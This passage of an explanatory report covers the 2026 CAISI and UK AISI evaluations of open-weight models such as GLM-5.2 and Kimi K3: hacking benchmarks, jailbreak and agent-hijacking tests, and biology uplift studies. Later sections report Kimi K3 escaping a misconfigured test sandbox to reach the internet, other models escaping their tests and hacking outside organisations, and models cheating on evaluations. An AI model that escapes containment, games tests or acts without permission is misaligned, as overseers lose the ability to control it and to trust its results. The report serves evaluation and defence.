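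The strongest closed models still scored far higher. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. CAISI recorded 21% for GLM-5.2, 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected organisations, scored 57%.

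CAISI also made its comparisons fairer than in 2025. It used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their server protections switched off for the capability tests, but used the public versions for the safeguard tests. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters for all tests.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with thirty requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of thirty publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed, so a user who got past the refusal often gained little. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, though the two tests differed.

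However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it. The tasks involve producing a working attack, but the prompts don't state a malicious purpose. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when a request isn't overtly malicious. The type of task probably also explains why SaferAI saw no refusals, as The Next Web reported. Defenders have legitimate reasons to request the same work, so a stricter model would also refuse some of them.

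In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the detail was correct.

The best news for ordinary users was that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. CAISI tried to hijack agents built on the model with 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. An automated system that kept inventing new attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the other open-weight models, though fewer than for the American closed ones. This protection is likely to last longer than the refusals, because the person running the model has no reason to remove it.

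CAISI wrote that safeguards for open-weight models "can be circumvented when self-hosted", however well they resist hostile prompts. It called its results a lower bound because they measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed. Removing them would probably have made little difference on the ExploitBench tasks, which the model wasn't refusing anyway, but a modified copy would presumably answer more of the biology questions.

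### UK AISI's tasks and simulated networks

In the same month, AISI published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro in two ways.

The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen need a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

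The second test was a set of simulated computer networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. The main one, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate zones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, describes a 32-step attack, grouped into nine milestones, that aims to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a model that gets stuck can't skip ahead. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

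A model starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could have broken in. Nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. A model that finished the range might still fail against a well-run company, so its result is better evidence of the threat to small organisations with weak defences.

On this range GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It reached the seventh step with slightly less computation than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at around step 11. GLM-5.2 matched a newer model on the separate tasks, so its lag is longer on the range. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, that the result "rhymes with" the idea that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. AISI was more cautious. It said that a stall may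 mean the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going, and that the results don't show which. It also considers the ranges weaker evidence than the tasks because it has fewer ranges.

On the range, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on that test must therefore be longer than seven months. AISI's headline estimate of "4 to 7 months" covers GLM-5.2 on both tests but V4 Pro only on the separate tasks.

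AISI compared the headline figure with a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the comparison is right, the lag has shortened considerably in a year. But the 2025 figures come from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, and the 2026 figures come from two models. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is in neither group.

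The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. An attacker could pay for about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though the extra runs would help little if the model kept getting stuck in the same place.

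CAISI found a much smaller price advantage than AISI, which had compared V4 Pro with a large, expensive model of similar hacking skill. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model it chose for its similar general ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. GPT-5.4 mini also scored 32% on CTF-Archive, the same as the estimate for V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about the same skill from OpenAI at a similar price, but would have to use it under OpenAI's filters and account monitoring.

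That difference is why AISI cares about the lag. It calls the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous model irreversible. The safeguards on the models it tested barely hindered its testing. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again.

### Why the lag estimates differ

The lag estimates differ partly because they cover different abilities. CAISI's eight-month figure for V4 Pro covers five kinds of ability, while AISI's five-month figure covers only hacking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's figures are six months overall and four for hacking. The agencies also compare different groups, with CAISI measuring how far Chinese models trail American ones and AISI measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, so the two comparisons came out much the same, but a strong American open-weight release would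 shorten the lag AISI measures and not the one CAISI measures.

The lag also jumps because closed models come out at uneven intervals. Clark read AISI's results on the separate tasks as putting V4 Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. V4 Pro is five months behind if it matches Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and eight months behind, as CAISI found, if it matches GPT-5, released in August 2025. A three-month difference in lag may therefore reflect only a small difference in scores.

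The lag can disappear on some tasks. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 performed on a par with the leading American models. Their benchmarks covered investigating security incidents and finding flaws. CAISI's and AISI's harder tests also required models to turn flaws into working attacks or complete a long attack, and GLM-5.2 fell behind on those tasks. The companies' results matter because finding a flaw is useful to an attacker, but they cover an earlier stage of an attack.

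Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning how testers set up and prompt a model. AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and so probably underestimates them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt does little more than tell the model how to format its answer. Small changes in set-up probably affect hacking scores too. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's assessment, and 24.4% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI published later in July.

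"Slightly" may be an understatement for the most capable attackers. Both agencies tested the models as published, but someone who has the weights can also train the model further on hacking tasks. Tse and colleagues had asked developers to assess that kind of well-resourced user. Such an attacker might close some of the gap that the agencies measured, but neither agency published a test of further training, so how much is unknown.

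Disagreements like these continued with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, in an assessment that *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates to 17 September. NIST put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Both figures concern hacking, so the scope of the tests doesn't explain the difference.

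Other results suggest that GLM-5.3's gap with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models depends on the kind of test. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had argued for keeping such abilities restricted, found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos model. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

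Estimates of the lag also go out of date. Testers count it from the day an open-weight model is released, and the gap then grows as closed models improve, until a newer open-weight model comes out. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models in general lag by three to six months. It suggests that tighter American rules on renting advanced chips, and stronger defences against copying closed models' abilities by training on their answers, could widen the gap for Chinese models to about nine months.

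### What a lag leaves out

A lag shows how old the matching closed model is, but very little about how much weaker the open-weight model is than today's best. GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind, yet on "The Last Ones" it averaged 11 steps when the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to The Decoder. The leading models had improved abruptly in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before that jump. Around that time, GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts and became the second model to finish it, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. If they did, with the same delay, open-weight models would match models like Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026. GLM-5.3 came out at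 the beginning of that period and nearly matched them on Anthropic's test, though not on Irregular's.

Defenders can treat the lag as a rough warning time. It is less useful for judging marginal risk, because attackers shut out of closed models gain only what a release adds to the open-weight models they could already download. On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the puzzles, and V4 Pro, about two months older, solved an estimated 32%. That gain is real but fairly small, and Kimi K3 added another within weeks.

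## Kimi K3, assessed four days before its weights were published

Government results on R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 came out when anyone could already download the models. CAISI, for instance, finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after its release. The assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out before the weights did. Moonshot opened the model to users of its own service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot then had four days in which it could still respond to a government finding of dangerous capability by withholding the weights.

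In its launch post, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3, rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Moonshot conceded that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 took first place in a public ranking of models that build web pages, and its debut set off a sell-off in AI shares. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model.

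K3 is also very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold. Few people would run K3 at home, so publishing the weights would mainly serve hosting companies and organisations with enough hardware.

### What the two agencies found

Earlier in July, AISI had said it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were public. The joint assessment came sooner and was narrower. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the agencies say they ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they don't describe. Since nobody could download the weights yet, they presumably ran the tests on a model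 hosted on someone else's servers, most likely Moonshot's.

They published results for ExploitBench and for "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that AISI had used on GLM-5.2:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on "The Last Ones" | step 17 of 32 | step 11 | step 28.5 |
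| Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | 1 in 10 | none reported | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

According to TechInformed, ExploitBench grades 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 got further than GLM-5.2 but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks. That result is fairly firm, though a model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty.

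The success rate on the network is less certain, because only one of the ten attempts completed it. If every attempt had the same chance, that result would fit a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%. The complete run also pulls up the average, since the other nine attempts must have averaged about step 15. TechInformed adds that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so step 17 is less than halfway through the attack in terms of effort.

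An AISI publication dated 21 July reported that AISI had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The joint assessment doesn't mention whether anyone checked K3's complete run for a shortcut. If K3 took one, the run is weaker evidence of skill. Another AISI publication from that summer found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability. K3's attempts stopped at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Anyone running the weights can set any limit they can afford, so K3 might do better than it did in the test.

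K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Unlike CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, the joint assessment reports no test with openly malicious requests. It shows that K3 will do offensive work when a tester sets the task, but not whether K3 refuses users who state a criminal purpose. If the agencies did use Moonshot's service, the company's server filters did not stop the work either, and people who download the weights would face even fewer safeguards.

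### Behind the frontier and still dangerous

UK AISI and CAISI call K3's performance "significantly below" that of the most recent frontier models. They also conclude that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. The second finding matters more to a firm with a dozen computers and no security staff, because K3 could threaten its network even if other models would attack it more reliably.

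The second statement rests on one run in an artificial setting, as the agencies acknowledge. As in AISI's earlier tests, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. Its builders had also included a path for an attacker to find. Real small firms often have no defenders either, but an attacker isn't guaranteed a route to their data. Saying that K3 "can" attack such firms is fair as long as readers understand that it succeeded once, in a simulated network designed to have a way in.

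The comparison with frontier models also has problems. The agencies calculated an overall hacking score for K3 using the method CAISI had used for V4 Pro, but they had only the 41 ExploitBench tasks to base it on. The other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so the agencies gave K3 a wider margin of error. A single test of exploit writing cannot show whether K3 is better or worse at, for example, breaking weak encryption. The Decoder speculated about why K3 might be weaker at exploits than at other work. If Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, as the White House alleged, Anthropic's filters would have kept most of the hacking material out of them.

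K3 also looks further behind the models it was compared with than it would have looked against those available a few months earlier. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, not very far below the 41% that CAISI had recorded for GPT-5.5, one of the two models behind April's jump, though scores from the two assessments are only roughly comparable. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts and K3 in 1 of 10, which is not a statistically significant difference with so few attempts. Four closed models had completed the network by the time of the joint assessment, and K3 was the fifth model to do so.

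The American models' scores also overstate what an attacker can get from them, because the agencies tested them without the server safeguards that the public versions have. An attacker who has K3's weights gets everything the agencies measured.

### The four days

The joint assessment makes no recommendations, such as that Moonshot delay the weights or strengthen the safeguards, and it doesn't mention telling the company about the results before publication. Neither WIRED's survey of the officials handling Chinese AI nor *China’s Moonshot to release breakthrough Kimi K3 AI model for download*, a Bloomberg story in The Business Times from the eve of the release, mentions any request to change or postpone the release. Someone may have asked privately, but there is no public sign of it.

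The Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 offline six weeks earlier, but American officials could not order Moonshot, which is in Beijing, to stop. They could still have asked publicly. A joint request from two governments, with test results attached, would have taken little effort and put the company's answer on record.

Moonshot seems not to have commented publicly on the hacking results. Bloomberg reported that the company had not responded to questions about that week's White House accusations about banned chips and copying from American models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, had said he wanted to win users through openness and wider availability, which gave Moonshot a commercial reason to keep to its release date. It published the weights on schedule on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

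American officials treated the assessment mainly as a sign of who was ahead in AI. On the day it came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his team had found K3 worse than the leading American models in key tests. WIRED described this as playing down K3's capabilities. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump adviser who was the White House's AI czar until March, agreed with Lutnick the same day, writing that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

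A week earlier, when K3 launched, Sacks had called the news concerning and blamed politicians who were blocking data centres and wanted new agencies to approve models in advance. The next day, in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria". After 23 July he argued that America was still ahead and would stay ahead as long as it kept releasing models. He drew the same lesson from K3's strength as from its weakness, so it is hard to see what assessment results would have changed his advice.

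White House spokesperson Elizabeth Huston similarly told WIRED that the administration was "doubling down on innovation" to widen the gap with the rest of the world. Other officials were more hostile to Chinese developers, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions, but over copying rather than hacking. One senior official told WIRED that the debate inside the administration had ten sides. CAISI was poorly placed to press its own view because its director, Chris Fall, had resigned that same week.

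The assessment's structure made this interpretation easy. Its opening summary begins with the gap between K3 and the American models and includes the safeguards finding, but it leaves out the complete run and the sentence about small, weakly defended systems, which both come near the end. Press coverage was similarly split. The Decoder put the gap in its headline, while TechInformed opened with the successful run.

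According to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published the day after the assessment, Washington and Beijing had spent the week arguing about whose models others should use. Beijing's public reply, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, dealt with the accusation of copying. Anthropic's Dario Amodei did raise misuse, in response to an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in favour of open models. Caixin Global (2026) reports that he agreed with much of the letter but denied that open weights inherently make security easier, and repeated his call for mandatory safety tests.

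Postponing the release of the weights would have kept K3 on Moonshot's own service, where the company could monitor accounts and ban customers. That service was already open, so no one would have lost access. Moonshot could also have used the time to add refusals, although skilled users would soon have removed them, or to train a version with less hacking ability. According to Ding and Anderson, it eventually did roughly the latter with its next model, K3.1 Pro. Four days was far too short for that kind of retraining, and too short for small firms to improve their defences.

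Hosts were better placed to use the four days, since they could decide whether to offer K3 and what filters to add. The assessment showed that they could not rely on the model's own safeguards. Bloomberg Intelligence noted that the main AI platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not yet support the Chinese open-weight models, so the decision fell largely to smaller companies. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence requires some companies that sell access to K3 to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot could in principle use these agreements to require filters, but the terms TechInformed describes cover commercial matters such as branding and don't apply to a company's internal use.

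### Tests after the release

UK AISI promised a follow-up on the published weights, but none appears on its blog, which has posts up to late October. UK AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment on 12 August without stating what they had changed. The updated text still describes the weights as "slated" for release by 27 July and still relies on ExploitBench alone for the overall score, which suggests that they did not redo the tests on the downloaded model. Doing so would probably have removed the limits that the agencies blamed on hosting.

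The security firm Irregular tested K3 on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, closed models began to solve some scenarios in early 2026, and K3 now solves some too. Irregular still found the strongest closed models clearly ahead, and it attributes their lead more to reliability over a long operation than to knowledge of hacking. This fits K3's record on "The Last Ones", where it could reach the end but seldom did.

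### The escape from a test environment

In the first week of August, news outlets reported that K3 had broken out of a UK government test environment. Frontier Security, an American research firm, had run the test and announced the result. K3 got out of a sandbox (a sealed-off space for running risky programs) built with software from the UK government's AISI (RANE, 2026), which shares many of its testing tools with outsiders. Some headlines and later summaries don't make this clear, and readers could easily conclude that AISI had lost control of the model during a government test. AISI did disclose an incident in its own hacking tests that summer, but it involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 acting without permission.

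K3 reached the internet from inside the sandbox. According to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, it did not then attack anyone, whereas American models that had escaped their tests in the preceding weeks had hacked outside organisations. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, reported that the sandbox had been set up incorrectly. K3 therefore used an existing gap, which is weaker evidence of hacking skill than escaping a correctly configured sandbox would be.

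Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, went further, telling Bloomberg that K3 lacked guardrails and that this made it "a very good hacking model". But the joint assessment had already measured both the guardrails and the hacking skill more carefully. The new evidence from the incident is that K3 went outside the space its testers had given it, apparently because this helped with the task. An ordinary business that gives a K3 agent access to its systems should worry about this behaviour even if no attacker is involved. TechInformed points such businesses to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends deciding who can stop an agent, and giving it as little access as possible, before connecting it to real data.

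Frontier Security warned that other capable models would probably find the same shortcut as K3, according to Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*. This warning was the most useful part of the announcement, because the sandbox's maintainers can fix the fault and testers have good reason to install the fix. On 1 October AISI published an account of security changes to its own evaluations, including a list of work still to do.

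Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) cited both the safeguards finding and the escape as "security vulnerabilities" and asked how the department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. He requested answers by 1 September.

The Commerce Department could do little about either of these so-called vulnerabilities, because one was a property of weights that Moonshot had already published and the other involved a private firm's test on British software. Khanna's criticism of CAISI itself was stronger. CAISI still had no permanent director, and he cited reports that the administration had blocked some of its assessments and that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models. The K3 assessment contains no such results, although the administration called for censorship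 tests in its own AI Action Plan.

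## Kimi K2.5 and the evidence on chemical and biological misuse

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Moonshot had published no safety evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, when outside researchers evaluated it in 2026, after its weights were already public. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* compared the model with two closed models, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and examined how it handled weapons-related requests.

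Evaluations of this kind mostly measure how well a model answers difficult science questions and how often it refuses dangerous ones. Neither result shows whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The best evidence of that comes from experiments with people, but these are slow and expensive, and few researchers have run them.

### Test scores and refusals

K2.5's successors have since been given a wider set of biology tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve others, including Kimi K2.6 and K3. Reflection wanted to show that publishing Beam would add no danger, so it had an interest in finding that other models were at least as capable. It used question sets written by specialists, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of them.

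| Subject of the test | Expert reference | Kimi K3 | Beam | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 59.3 |
| Advanced research problems | 14 | 47.9 | 37.9 | 47.9 |
| Virology laboratory methods | 21.1 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 |

Lucky guessing can't explain these scores. Each question in the molecular biology and virology tests lists four to ten statements, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others, so each question has between 16 and 1,024 possible selections. The comparison with experts is also fairly favorable to the experts, because in at least two of the tests they answered only questions matched to their own fields.

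All thirteen models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%, so the test is little help in judging which release is more dangerous. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used Item Response Theory, the method behind CAISI's overall scores, and concluded that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. They found that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory are the most relevant to real risks.

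Reflection concluded that Beam would add nothing material to what people could already download. Meta had reasoned the same way about an open-weight programming model. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the model did no better on biological tests than comparable open models such as gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Both conclusions are reasonable for a single release, but Tse and colleagues had warned about the effect of every developer comparing its model only with earlier ones. Open-weight models as a group now score well above the experts, and no single release was held responsible for this.

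The models differed much more in how often they refused than in what they knew. Reflection tested refusals with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A model should refuse 398 of them, which relate to catastrophic harm or to legitimate research that someone could exploit, and answer the other 144. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the dangerous prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%. None of the other ten models, which included K2.6, K3 and GLM-5.2, refused more than 35.9%. All thirteen answered at least 97% of the harmless prompts, so the three that refused most often lost little usefulness on this test.

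These results have weaknesses. BioTIER counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong, and it doesn't test what happens when a user keeps pressing over several messages. Three of the tested models (K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) also decided, by majority vote, whether each reply was a refusal.

A high refusal rate can also be misleading, because a model that refused every biology question would score perfectly on the dangerous prompts but be useless to a biology student. *RefusalBench*, a study of 18 leading models, therefore also used Youden's J, which is usually the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses. On BioTIER, Beam refused 64.6% of dangerous requests and 2.8% of harmless ones, which gives a J of about 0.62. In *RefusalBench*, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh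 by overall refusal rate.

*RefusalBench* also found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere. Nearly all of these refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from the service around the model rather than from the model itself. Comparing a closed model's refusals with those of a downloaded Kimi model therefore has the same drawback as CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with closed models.

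*RefusalBench* found no sign that a developer's country predicted how often its models refused, though it included only one European model. Country also explains Reflection's results poorly. The three models that refused most came from American companies, but so did Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was in the lower-refusal group with the Chinese models.

### From an answer to a working experiment

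A model's correct answer can do harm only if a person acts on it. That person must know what to ask, notice when the model is wrong, obtain the right materials and do the work by hand. A refusal rate doesn't measure any of these steps. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, and a beginner may not be able to phrase the question at all.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that models now greatly improve people's access to biological information, but that their benefit across the whole process of making a weapon is "low, uncertain, and non-monotonic", meaning that newer models don't always help more. It notes a dip for Claude Opus 4.6 in one trial of the whole process and suggests this may be because models perform worse when they recognise a trial as a test.

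The best experiment on the laboratory end of this gap, from the research company Active Site, is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. One was a 2025 pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which gave some participants ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and others the internet alone.

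Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and attempted five tasks. The tasks model producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Staff gave the participants goals and safety training but no instructions. The participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

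Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that the models hindered participants, and it gives no sign that they helped.

Other results suggested that the models may have helped. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without them. They also grew cells about six days sooner on average. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

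Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the data. They estimated that a person with AI help was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a person without it. The 95% range ran from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They estimated an 86% probability that AI help had a positive effect.

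The trial's null result is weak reassurance. The researchers designed it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the central tasks. So few did that, by their own calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The tasks were also simpler than real work, and the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial doesn't show that the successful participants could have produced a virus on their own.

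The study does show that the models were less useful than their test scores suggested. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and they thought the models were less useful in the eighth week than in the second.

### Results that age quickly

The trial used closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with their safety filters turned off. Its results are relevant to open-weight models because someone running downloaded weights faces no server filters either. The newest OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI later judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5 overall, though it didn't test the two on biological misuse. If the comparison holds for biology, the trial roughly shows how much help people could get from a free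 download in the spring of 2026. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are newer and stronger.

Such experiments can't easily keep up with new models. According to METR (2026), a research organisation with a staff member among the trial's senior authors, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Its results came out six months after the last session. Open-weight models lag by four to eight months, so one may match the models in a trial at about the time the results appear. METR thinks later trials could be faster, since the team now knows how to run one, and notes that building a leading biology benchmark costs about as much.

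In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which can be done entirely on a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only a few of them right. Their notebooks showed that just 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method of joining them. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate among them was 41%, about twice the original 21%.

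The models had often given wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial to find greater uplift. This is plausible, but nobody has yet repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The prediction also applies only to the parts of the work that a computer can check, and 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices still failed.

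Biologists disagree about how much protection the difficulty of manual laboratory work provides. Tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only through practice, is the usual reason for doubting that a chatbot could make a beginner dangerous. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, because more than half of the complete beginners without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But very few people in either group finished the central sequence, so some of the difficulty is real.

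On tasks done entirely at a computer, the measured help is much larger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which novices using AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as those with the internet alone. Together with the laboratory estimate of 1.4, this suggests that the models help most with reading, planning and analysis. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the laboratory estimate measures the chance of finishing a physical task rather than the accuracy of answers.

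### A planning trial with Kimi K3

Reflection AI also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 directly in a small trial. It recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave ten of them Kimi K3 and the other ten a pre-release version of Beam. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the assigned model, and nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria. Reflection and its contractor left out several important criteria so that the scoring guide could not help anyone reconstruct the virus.

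The K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group scored 0.4, but eight of the ten people using K3 and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero. One person using K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection saw slight evidence that Beam was safer and concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

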